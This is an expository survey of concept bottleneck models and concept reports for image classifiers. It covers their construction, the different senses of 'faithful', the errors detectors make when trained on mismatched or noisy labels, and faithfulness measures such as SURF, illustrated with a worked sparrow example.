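# Concept reports for image classifiers: their faithfulness and their use in judging reliability

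## What a concept report is and how one is made

A concept report is a short list of named visual features, such as "striped chest" or "white throat", that accompanies the output of an image classifier and marks each feature as detected or not detected in the image. A classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives each image one label from a fixed set, such as two hundred bird species or "benign" and "malignant". Someone who cannot tell two species of sparrow apart may still be able to tell whether a chest has stripes, and so may notice when a label rests on a mistake.

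Suppose a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, and a classifier has to choose between that species and Le Conte's sparrow. It predicts Le Conte's, wrongly, with this report:

| Feature | Evidence for | Score | Report | In the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Le Conte's | +0.6 | detected | present |
| Warm-coloured chest | Le Conte's | −0.3 | not detected | absent |
| Plain sides | Le Conte's | −0.2 | not detected | absent |
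| Crested head | Savannah | −0.7 | not detected | absent |
| White throat | Savannah | +0.5 | detected | present |
| Striped chest | Savannah | −0.4 | not detected | present |

Five entries are right and the last is wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, chose these six features for a real classifier of the two species, and they illustrate their system with a bird whose undetected stripes lead to a wrong label. (Only the missed stripes come from their illustration. The scores and the other entries are hypothetical.)

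A neural network turns an image into successive layers of unnamed numbers, called activations, and computes the label from the last layer. A concept detector converts the image or the activations into one score per named feature. These features are called concepts, but definitions vary. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) give two in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. A concept can be a human-interpretable feature that is *important for the model's decision* or, in the definition they adopt, a notion that natural language can describe. The second definition is safer here because the first assumes that the listed feature contributed to the label, which should be checked.

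### Building the network around the list

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the most direct recipe in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and during training they penalised any disagreement between unit *j* and the human annotation for concept *j*. The network up to that layer is the concept encoder, *g*, and the rest is the label predictor, *f*. For an image *x*, the model first computes the concept scores *g*(*x*) and then the label *f*(*g*(*x*)). The layer is called a bottleneck because the scores are the only input to *f*, so everything that reaches the label passes through them.

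Training requires images that carry both a label *y* and concept annotations *c*. There are three ways to go about it:

- *Independent* training fits *g* to predict the annotated concepts from images, and separately fits *f* to predict labels from the annotated concepts. In use, *f* then receives the scores from *g*, with all their errors, although it learned from clean annotations.
- *Sequential* training fits *g* in the same way, freezes it, and fits *f* on the scores that *g* produces. This lets *f* adjust to the typical mistakes of *g*.
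- *Joint* training fits both at once. It minimises the label loss of *f*(*g*(*x*)) plus λ times the summed concept losses of *g*(*x*).

The number λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. As λ shrinks to zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary classifier with an unusually narrow layer, and as λ grows, the joint model approaches the sequential model.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that has since become the standard test for these models, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network with the same narrow layer got 17.5% of the species wrong, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two. The joint model lost the least accuracy because joint training may alter what the concept units respond to whenever that improves the label, which is a little worrying.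 *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as the scheme that keeps scores closest to their human meaning but loses some accuracy, and sequential training as the compromise.

All three models got only about 3% of the concepts wrong, but that figure is based on annotations that describe species, not individual photographs. Koh and colleagues set these annotations by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of view. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species-level annotations with what annotators had recorded for individual photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

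### Adding the list to a finished network

Most existing classifiers have no concept layer, and most datasets have no concept annotations. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore add concepts to a trained network without changing it. For the concept "stripes", they run images with and without stripes through the frozen network and record the activations. They then fit a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept vector *v*. For a new image with activations *a*, the concept score is ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ / ‖*v*‖², which measures how far the activations extend in the direction of "stripes". Finally, they fit a simple linear predictor that turns the scores into a label.

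Fifty pairs of images per concept were enough, and they could come from a collection quite different from the classifier's training data. How much performance the conversion lost depended on how well the available concepts suited the task. On a skin-lesion task, a bottleneck of eight dermatological concepts scored 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network (on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with 170 general-purpose visual concepts.

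To recover such losses, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that works directly from the activations and makes up for what the concepts miss. It brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 back to 68%. But the label then depends partly on the second predictor, whose contribution is not described by any concept on the list. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that any side channel has this drawback, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise counts it as a loss of faithfulness to the bottleneck.

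Annotating even fifty pairs of images per concept is a lot of work when there are hundreds of concepts, so much of the later research uses a vision-language model for the annotation, usually CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to place images and texts in a common space, so that a photograph of stripes lies near the word "stripes". If the frozen network is CLIP's image network, the word's position can serve as the concept vector, and no example images are needed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 527 concepts obtained this way to raise the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 bottleneck from 52% to 60%.

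CLIP can also supply the annotations for other networks. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts, and the concept layer is trained using CLIP's similarity scores between each image and each phrase instead of human annotations. The method works best on images that CLIP handles well, and the paper recommends human annotations, where they exist, for specialised fields such as medicine. More recently, *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reported a way to convert frozen classifiers into concept bottleneck models without CLIP or image-concept annotations, tested on over 40 classifiers.

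The distinction between building concepts into a classifier and adding them afterwards is not sharp. The sparrow classifier of Bogani and colleagues counts as a concept bottleneck model with independent training, yet its encoder is a frozen CLIP network with one support vector machine per concept on top. The six support vector machines were trained on 4,745 photographs of other species. Only the label predictor, a logistic regression with six weights, was trained on the two sparrow species, using 51 photographs.

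### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

Both routes so far start from a list of names and look for each one in the network. Researchers can also start from the activations. They collect these for a large set of images, then either cluster them or use a matrix factorisation, such as principal component analysis, to break them down into a small number of recurring directions. Each cluster or direction is a candidate concept, which somebody still has to name. Lee and colleagues say this approach covers everything the task needs, since nobody has to guess the right concepts in advance, but that some of the concepts it finds may mean nothing to a human reader.

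*Concepts from Representations* (2026) automates that last step. A multimodal language model summarises and scores the extracted concepts, and a selection procedure keeps some of them. The method then rebuilds each image's activations as a sparse combination of the selected concepts, and a linear layer predicts the label from that combination.

A direction found in this way certainly exists in the network, so an error is more likely to be in its name, which is a conjecture about what the direction responds to. If a direction responds equally to streaky plumage and dry grass, the name "striped chest" will seem right as long as the sparrows in the images sit on bare branches rather than in dry grass.

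### From scores to a list, and back by intervention

All these methods produce scores, which must be turned into a yes or no for each concept on the list. The simplest rule converts each score to a probability and counts the concept as present if the probability is at least 0.5. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls the resulting values "hard" and the graded ones "soft". For similarity scores, which have no natural midpoint, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) splits the scores into two clusters and puts the boundary between them. Both rules are reasonable, but they can disagree about the same image, so an entry near the boundary depends as much on the choice of rule as on the bird in the image.

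The cut also discards information that the label predictor may still use. In the table above the cut-off is zero, so "plain sides" at −0.2 and "crested head" at −0.7 look identical in the report. Suppose every Savannah feature has a weight of +1, every Le Conte's feature has a weight of −1, and a positive total means Savannah. The total is (−0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4) − (0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2) = −0.7, so the label is Le Conte's. A second photograph of a Savannah sparrow, whose stripes also go undetected, might have scores of +0.1, −0.9, −0.8, −0.1, +0.9 and −0.1, in the order of the table. All six entries in the report would be the same, but the total would be +2.3 and the label would be Savannah. Bogani and colleagues, whose label predictor also works from graded scores, told participants in the instructions that identical lists could come with different labels.

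In an *intervention*, a person overwrites one concept value by hand, and the model recomputes the label from the altered scores. For the first sparrow, setting "striped chest" to +1 raises the total from −0.7 to +0.7, and the prediction changes to Savannah. In the interface of Bogani and colleagues, one click on a feature replaces its score with the opposite extreme, −1 or +1, and a second click restores the original. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, the sequential and joint label predictors took scores without fixed limits, so they set "present" to the 95th percentile of the concept's score over the training images and "absent" to the 5th.

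Koh and colleagues stress that the change affects a number inside the model, not the real object. In their example, swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could well improve its estimate of the arthritis, even though inducing or curing the swelling would not affect the disease.

### Where the idea came from

Classifiers that predict attributes first and then labels go back at least to 2009, when two groups built them for faces and for animals. Networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon beat them on accuracy, and researchers turned to looking for concepts inside those networks after training. In 2017, Network Dissection, by David Bau and colleagues, matched individual units to labelled visual concepts. A year later, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which defines a concept by example images and represents it as a direction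 across many units. Lee and colleagues explain the move from single units to directions by noting that networks tend to spread information over many units. The post-hoc bottleneck of 2022 took its concept vectors from TCAV.

Koh and colleagues returned to the bottleneck in 2020 and gave two reasons for preferring it to looking for concepts in a network after training. The first was accuracy. Linear detectors fitted to an ordinary bird classifier got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% for a bottleneck trained independently or sequentially. The second was that even a detector that read "narrow joint space" perfectly from a network's activations would not show whether the diagnosis depended on that concept.

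### Three things a report can be true of

A report can be true or false as a description of the image, of the network's internal state, and of the decision. The word "faithful" tends not to distinguish these three questions, two of which the second reason already separates.

One entry in the sparrow's report describes the image incorrectly, as anyone can see by looking at the chest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" to mean accurate about the image. They define a concept layer as faithful if its scores come as close as possible, on average over the task's images, to the concepts present. They note that work on leakage, meaning information in the concept scores beyond the named concepts, uses the word differently.

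The photograph alone can't show whether the report is true of the network. The chest may be in shadow, and the network's activations for this bird may be just like those for a bird without stripes. Then "striped chest: not detected" is wrong about the sparrow but correct about the network. It is also the most useful entry on the list, because it shows where the classifier went wrong. Alternatively, the activations may register the stripes, but the detector, having learned from other species, draws its boundary in the wrong place. The entry looks the same but is now false about both the sparrow and the network. The first case calls for a better network, the second for a better detector. One way to tell them apart would be to fit a new detector to the same activations, this time using photographs of these two sparrows. If it finds the stripes in new photographs of this kind, the information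 was in the activations. If it doesn't, the question stays somewhat open, since a network can hold information in a form that a simple detector misses.

A concept report can also be right or wrong about how the classifier reached its decision. In the worked example, the label is computed from a sum that includes the stripe score, so the wrong score contributed to the wrong label, as the intervention confirms. If the same six detectors were instead attached to a finished classifier that computes its label directly from the activations, the list could be right about both the bird and the network, but editing its entries would not change the label.

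An intervention that does change the label, however, shows only that the label depends on the score filed under "striped chest", not that the score measures stripes. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish two failures: a label can draw on information that the concepts do not express, or a score can respond to something other than its concept, such as the general look of the species. In the second case, the label predictor has learned to use the "stripes" score as evidence of that general look. If a person inspects the chest and corrects the score, the predictor will use the correction in the same way, although it describes only the stripes.

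### One prediction and the overall record

Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier may want to know whether one label is right, such as the sparrow's, or how often its labels are right, as when choosing software for a bird survey. The classifier of Bogani and colleagues was correct on 81.4% of its test photographs, or 48 of 59. That figure is useful for choosing software, but it is little help in judging a single label, because it is the same for every photograph and doesn't show which eleven were labelled wrongly. A concept report differs from photograph to photograph, so it could at least identify some of those errors.

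The reverse inference, from one report to the overall record, is weak. A single wrong entry is only one observation, and the label may still be right. The report for the second sparrow above missed the same stripes as the first, but the species was correct. Judging the record requires many images and their true labels.

Experiments with users often measure something close to each of these judgements without fully separating them. Bogani and colleagues asked participants to choose a species for each of ten birds, which tests how people handle individual predictions. Afterwards, those who had worked with the classifier used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with eight statements about it as a whole, such as whether it could do the task better than a novice. Two of the statements concerned how dependably the classifier was right, and one was that a user could count on it to be correct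 all the time. But rating agreement is not the same as estimating how many labels in a hundred are right, and Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire did not separate trust in the detected concepts from trust in the label.

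## Whether the detector finds the concept it names

The usual performance figures do little to show whether a wrong entry comes from the network or from the detector. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, complain that most work on bottlenecks that learn from vision-language models focuses mainly on how often the label is right. A model that gets the label right from its concept scores has not necessarily got the concepts right.

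### Good labels from meaningless scores

Suppose a network's activations for an image are just two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Somebody picks two directions at random and computes the scores

*s*₁ = 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂ and *s*₂ = 0.8*a*₁ − 0.6*a*₂.

We can call *s*₁ "striped chest" and *s*₂ "white throat". The names are nonsense, but 0.6*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂ equals *a*₁, and 0.8*s*₁ − 0.6*s*₂ equals *a*₂. A label predictor can therefore compute anything from the two scores that it could have computed from the activations.

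Schmalwasser and colleagues show that much the same is true of real networks. An image may produce hundreds or thousands of activations, but these tend to vary in far fewer independent ways, say *m*. If they lie in a flat *m*-dimensional space, then *a* = *Uz*, where *z* is a list of *m* numbers and *U* is a fixed matrix. A random matrix *P* turns the activations into *K* scores, *s* = *PUz*. If *K* is at least *m*, *PU* has full column rank with probability one, so its pseudoinverse recovers *z* from the scores, and multiplying *z* by *U* gives the activations. Every step is linear, so a linear label predictor can absorb them all into its weights. If the activations lie near a curved surface instead, the recovery is only approximate. The number of random scores needed then grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only logarithmically with the number of activations. Schmalwasser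 and colleagues add that some data may not have this low-dimensional structure.

On CIFAR-100, they drew the "concept" directions at random, froze them, and trained only a linear label predictor on the resulting scores. As they used more random scores, the accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks of the same size with real concepts, taken from annotated images or from vision-language models, were only marginally more accurate. The results on the CUB bird photographs showed the same pattern.

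This makes some earlier results harder to interpret. Part of the accuracy that Yuksekgonul and colleagues gained on CIFAR-100 with a longer list of concepts may have come simply from the 357 extra numbers. This is much less of a concern with the six-concept bottleneck for the two sparrows, since six numbers are probably too few to carry the information in the activations.

### Detectors trained on other images

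Someone who adds a detector for "striped" to a finished network has to train it on whatever annotated images exist, and these may show fabrics and zebras rather than sparrows. Schmalwasser and colleagues bound the damage with a 2010 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues on learning from one collection of data and predicting on another:

error on the task's images ≤ error on the detector's training images + ½*d* + λ.

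The term *d* measures how different the two collections are for detectors of a given type. Any two such detectors disagree at some rate on each collection, and *d* is twice the largest gap between the two rates for any pair. If two detectors agree on nearly all fabrics but disagree on many sparrows, training on fabrics gives no way to choose between them. The term λ is the lowest combined error that a single detector can achieve on the two collections.

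Checking every pair of detectors is impossible, but *d* can be estimated by training a classifier to tell from the activations which collection an image belongs to. If that classifier errs at a rate ε, then *d* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when it can only guess and 2 when it never errs. This estimate needs no concept labels for the task's images. On a synthetic dataset called Elements, its correlation with the actual change in the detectors' error from one collection to another was above 0.9. For CUB and Broden, a large collection of annotated images often used to train concept detectors, the correlation was above 0.85, though two collections allow few comparisons.

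The paper treats λ as negligible on the grounds that a concept means the same thing in every collection. That seems fine for red squares, but I'd be more careful with stripes. Even if people agree on what "striped" means for both shirts and sparrows, λ will be large unless a single linear boundary in the activations separates striped from plain in both.

 Nothing guarantees that such a boundary exists.

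Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, had already observed the effect in practice. They explained a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, first using concept labels from one collection of photographs, ADE20k, and then using labels from another, Pascal. The concepts that best predicted the label "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also one of the main concepts for cornfields. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k's.

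They then used Network Dissection to name 123 individual units of the same network. About half of the units got very different names from the two collections (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units responded strongly to both of their concepts, which would make both names partly right. Since the network was the same throughout, most of these differences must come from the images.

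Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how badly a collection fits. They retrained the network's last layer on Pascal images to reproduce the network's own predictions. Even with all the activations available, the retrained layer matched only 63.7% of those predictions. The match was 75.7% with ADE20k, and 89.3% for a bird classifier with the CUB test images. An explanation limited to the named concepts is unlikely to do better.

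### Detectors trained on wrong labels

Training on the task's own images avoids the mismatch, but those images need labels. If a vision-language model supplies them, some will be wrong, and how much the errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern.

For one concept, let *c* be the true label of an image, *c̃* the label that the vision-language model supplies, and *ĉ* the detector's prediction from the activations *a*. For the usual linear detectors, the gradient of the training loss on one image is proportional to (*ĉ* − *c̃*)*a*, the prediction error times the activations. Training stops when this averages out to zero over the images, that is, when E[(*ĉ* − *c̃*)*a*] = 0. Would training on the true labels have stopped at the same place? The gradient there would be

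E[(*ĉ* − *c*)*a*] = E[(*ĉ* − *c̃*)*a*] + E[(*c̃* − *c*)*a*] = E[(*c̃* − *c*)*a*],

because the first term in the middle is zero. Only the label error times the activations remains. The detector is therefore as good as one trained on true labels if that product averages out to zero for every activation. This happens when the labels are all correct, and also when their errors have nothing to do with the activations.

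Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that reports a boat whenever it detects the texture of water. The errors then coincide with the activations for water, so the product of the two doesn't average out, and the detector learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. More images of the same kind won't help, since the model makes the same mistake on them.

Random labeling errors do much less harm, though they don't cancel entirely. Suppose a quarter of all yes-or-no labels flip at random. Each flip turns a yes into a no where the concept is present and a no into a yes where it is absent, so the errors correlate with any activation that tracks the concept. This pulls the detector's probabilities toward 0.5. An image that certainly has stripes gets 0.75 instead of 1, and one that certainly has none gets 0.25 instead of 0. Both stay on the correct side of 0.5,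 so the yes-or-no list doesn't change.

This result applies to linear detectors on frozen activations, with enough images for the averages to be stable. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even moderate noise in the concept labels significantly worsened predictions and interpretability and made interventions less effective. One possible reason for the difference in results is that a large network, unlike a linear detector, can memorise individual wrong labels.

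### The Elements experiment

Measuring any of this requires knowing the true concepts. Elements consists of computer-generated objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small network on images with several objects, froze it, and then used it to classify single objects into 36 classes. They trained sets of concept detectors on its activations in various ways and predicted the class from each set twice, once with a predictor trained on the detectors' scores, as it would be in practice, and once with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes.

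| How the detectors learned | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, trained predictor | Label accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Images from the task, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
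| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Images from the task, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

(DINOv3 is another large vision model, which here takes CLIP's place. Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes.)

The trained predictor is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't show whether the detectors find the concepts they name. It has learned to correct for their errors, much as someone can tell the time from a clock they know is an hour slow. A reader of the concept report hasn't learned that correction and takes "striped" to mean striped. With detectors trained on abstract patterns, the correct rule gets only 21% of the labels right.

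In the first row, detectors trained on suitable images with true labels found every concept in the frozen activations. The network had therefore encoded the concepts and was not the source of error, so the errors in the other rows come from how the detectors learned. These two sources of error are rarely this easy to tell apart with photographs of birds.

Concept accuracy is a better guide than label accuracy, but it is also misleading. Suppose the 36 classes come from four shapes, three colours and three textures. Each object then has three of ten concepts, so a detector that never detected anything would be right 70% of the time. Compared with that, 0.77 is poor, and Grounding DINO's 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts when they were present. Detectors that learn from its labels can be right about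 most of the absent concepts but detect too few of the present ones for the correct rule to identify the class. That would explain a label accuracy of 0.04, barely above the 0.028 expected from random guessing. For this reason, Debole and colleagues measure how well each score ranks images with the concept above images without it, rather than plain accuracy.

The second row shows the opposite problem. Those detectors had almost exactly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the reference, where 1 means identical), and their scores were good enough for the correct rule, but only 70% of their yes-or-no answers were right. They had probably learned their cut-off from images full of striped objects and set it too high for a single one. A list of detected concepts would therefore contain errors, even though the underlying scores are fine.

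The row with random noise supports the argument about errors without a pattern. These detectors agreed with only 75% of the labels they had learned from, but with 98% of the true ones. Yet their directions were almost perpendicular to the reference directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.02. When many activations are correlated, very different directions can sort the same images in the same way. This weakens one of the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues, who compared vectors for 32 concepts learned from ADE20k with those learned from Pascal and found an average similarity below 0.1. The vectors were different, but the two detectors might still agree about a given photograph.

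Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking sources of labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranks best of the three, with a correlation of 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, although its detectors did worst under the correct rule. The differences are small, and the correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are, so it seems unwise to choose a source of labels by this correlation alone.

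The score of 0.04 is probably close to a worst case, because Grounding DINO learned from natural images and Elements shows geometric shapes on a white background. Debole and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's labels with expert annotations and found precision and recall above 90% on CUB, worse results on photographs of celebrities, and very poor ones on Shapes3D, another synthetic dataset. On CUB, Schmalwasser and colleagues still found significant correlations between label errors and activations for all three labellers, in the 50 concepts they examined. So the errors have a pattern there too, but significant correlations can be small, and these don't show how many entries in a report would be wrong.

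### Recovering the concept or reading the network

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a detector faithful if it correctly reports what is in the image. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, use the word for explanations that represent the model's internal computation. The two kinds of faithfulness hardly differ on Elements, because the network's activations contain every concept, but they can differ on bird photographs.

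Suppose the network has learned to treat streaky shadows as stripes, and so classifies a plain-chested bird in dappled light as a Savannah sparrow. A detector that reports "striped chest" is wrong about the bird, but its report shows what went wrong in the network. A second detector, which has learned to discount shadows by using other activations that encode the lighting, correctly reports no stripes. It is more faithful by the definition of Schmalwasser and colleagues, yet its report does not show the reason for the wrong label. The second detector is better for learning what is in the image, but it may well be worse for finding the classifier's mistakes.

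### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that explaining the label "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network detects the bed and infers the bedroom from it, which is hard to believe if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. They therefore trained linear detectors for the concepts on the activations of a standard network and compared them with the classifiers for the labels. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks images with the concept above the rest, adjusted for how common the concept is. For scenes, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for labels. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The label "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and each of the five concepts that best explained it scored lower, from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors.

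The comparison isn't quite even, because the concept detectors were linear layers on top of a network trained to recognise everyday objects, whereas the label classifiers were trained for their own task. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried a scene-trained network for the concepts and saw no significant difference. For birds, though, Koh and colleagues trained a whole network on the concepts and got only about 3% of them wrong. This low error rate doesn't settle whether the network finds the concepts, because the annotations describe species, and a network that recognises a species can fill in the wing pattern without using the wing.

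Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for signs that detectors respond to something other than the concepts they name. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score. In their CUB models, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the legs with any of the three saliency methods they used. This held for both joint and independent training, and on training images where the models had predicted the concept correctly. So a report's entry can be correct for an image even when the detector is not responding to the named feature.

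Later work found similar results. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye often contributed to scores for unrelated features. In one map, the score for a dagger-shaped bill depended on the bill, but so did the scores for other concepts. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that in a chest X-ray model with class-level concept labels, all concepts had very similar saliency maps. This is what one would expect if the labels are the cause, because when several features are always present or absent together in the annotations, nothing in training requires the network to distinguish them.

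Saliency maps are open to doubt, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. If a map covers the whole bird, the detector may be using the whole bird, or the method may be too imprecise to pick out the wing.

### Finding out which part failed

The most informative check is still to train a new detector on the same activations, using photographs from the task that people have carefully labeled, as in the first row of the Elements table. If a new linear detector also misses the stripes, a more flexible one might find them, but it might do so by computing the concept from information that the network never combined.

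The new detector can also succeed without having learned the concept. If nearly every Savannah sparrow in the new photographs shows its stripes, the detector may have learned to recognise the species rather than the stripes. To rule this out, the test needs photographs that show one without the other, such as Savannah sparrows seen from behind.

Training a second detector for the same concept on a different collection of images is an easier check. If the two disagree about a photograph, at least one is wrong. Both read the same activations, so the disagreement can't come from the network. Agreement is weaker evidence because both detectors may have learned the same mistake, especially if the same vision-language model labelled both collections.

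The estimate of *d* and a hand check of a few hundred labels can show in advance that a detector is likely to be unreliable, but they can't show which entries are wrong. The hand check should count missed concepts separately from false detections, or a labeller that rarely detects anything will look better than it is.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the input so that the concept appears or disappears. Of the two, only editing can show whether the network or the detector failed on a particular photograph, because correcting the prediction bypasses both. Someone could paint over the sparrow's stripes and compare the activations before and after. If the activations hardly change, the network wasn't registering the stripes. If they change a lot but the detector's score doesn't, the detector is more likely at fault. Almost any edit changes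 the activations somewhat, so the comparison needs a control, such as an equally large edit to the bird's back. Even then, the network may be responding to the retouching, since a painted chest can look unlike that of any real bird.

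## Whether the prediction depends on the listed concepts

A concept list can describe the photograph correctly even when the label doesn't depend on the listed concepts, for example when concept detectors are added to a trained classifier that doesn't use their output. A concept bottleneck model does compute the label from concept scores, but the report usually shows only some of the concepts, rounds their scores to yes or no, and omits their weights.

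Researchers check for dependence by removing concepts and watching the label, or by trying to rebuild the model's output from the explanation alone.

### Keeping and removing concepts

Let *c* be the concept scores for one image, *f* the label predictor and *S* the set of listed concepts. Let *c*[*S*] be *c* with every concept outside *S* set to a neutral value, usually zero, and let *c*[not *S*] be *c* with every concept in *S* set to that value.

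- The list is *sufficient* if *f*(*c*[*S*]) gives the same label as *f*(*c*).
- The list is *comprehensive* if *f*(*c*[not *S*]) gives a different label.

With the weights of +1 and −1 from the worked example, the first sparrow's six features contribute −0.6 (warm eyebrow), +0.3 (warm chest), +0.2 (plain sides), −0.7 (crest), +0.5 (white throat) and −0.4 (stripes). The total is −0.7, and a negative total means the prediction is Le Conte's.

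A report that shows only detected features would list the eyebrow and the throat. Keeping just those two gives −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, which is still Le Conte's, so the list is barely sufficient. Removing them gives −0.6, also Le Conte's, so the list isn't comprehensive. Removing the crest and the stripes, which the report would omit because the model did not detect them, gives +0.4 and changes the label to Savannah.

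The result also depends on what "removing" a concept means. In this model, zero means undecided and −1 means absent. Setting the eyebrow to zero gives −0.1 and the label stays the same, while setting it to −1 gives +0.9 and the label changes. Kumar and Ahuja object more generally that no choice of neutral value is guaranteed to delete a concept completely and leave the others alone, and that the altered scores may form a combination that no real image produces, where a network's output can be more or less arbitrary. For both reasons they reject deletion tests altogether. That seems too strict for the sparrow classifier, since a weighted sum behaves the same way everywhere, but unrealistic combinations are a serious problem when many nonlinear layers come after the deletion.

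### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

The alternative leaves the model alone. A *surrogate* is a rule *s* that takes the explanation *E*(*x*) of an image and computes what the model's output should be. If *φ*(*x*) is the actual output and *d* measures the distance between two outputs, the explanation's error is the average of

*d*(*φ*(*x*), *s*(*E*(*x*)))

over the images. Suppose a reader of the short sparrow report knows the contributions of the eyebrow and the throat and adds them up. The reader gets −0.1 where the model got −0.7, an error of 0.6. If the totals are log-odds, the reader would put the probability of Le Conte's at 0.52, while the model put it at 0.67. The label is the same, so the sufficiency test missed this difference.

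Much depends on the choice of *s*. Kumar and Ahuja think of it as the mental arithmetic that a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should therefore be as simple as possible and use everything the explanation contains, and the comparison should cover all the classes, not just the winning one. In their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, the rebuilt output for class *i* is

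*ŷᵢ* = Σₖ *αᵢₖ pᵢₖ*,

where *pᵢₖ* is how strongly the image's activations express the *k*-th concept for that class and *αᵢₖ* is the importance that the explanation assigns to it. SURF has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja report two errors. One is the average absolute difference between the outputs themselves, and the other is half the summed absolute difference between the class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1.

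There is no ground truth for faithfulness, so the measure was tested on explanations whose order of faithfulness was known in advance. The perfect explanation consisted of the classifier's own final weights. A worse one had randomised importances, and the worst had randomised concept directions as well. Two older measures, which came with the explanation methods ICE and ConceptSHAP, were tested in the same way. The classifier was a network that recognises objects in Caltech-101, a standard collection of photographs.

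| Explanation | ICE's measure: labels reproduced | ConceptSHAP's measure: labels reproduced | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so meaningless importances don't affect it. ConceptSHAP's measure, in the version trained with cross-entropy loss, scores random directions far higher than the classifier's own weights. Its surrogate is a small neural network with a million trained parameters. This network, which a reader doesn't have, can probably recover the output from meaningless directions, much as the label predictors of Schmalwasser and colleagues did from random scores.

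Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same classifier, allowing each method five concepts per class. All seven find their concepts in the activations, as directions or small groups of directions.

| Method | Probability error | Labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
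| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

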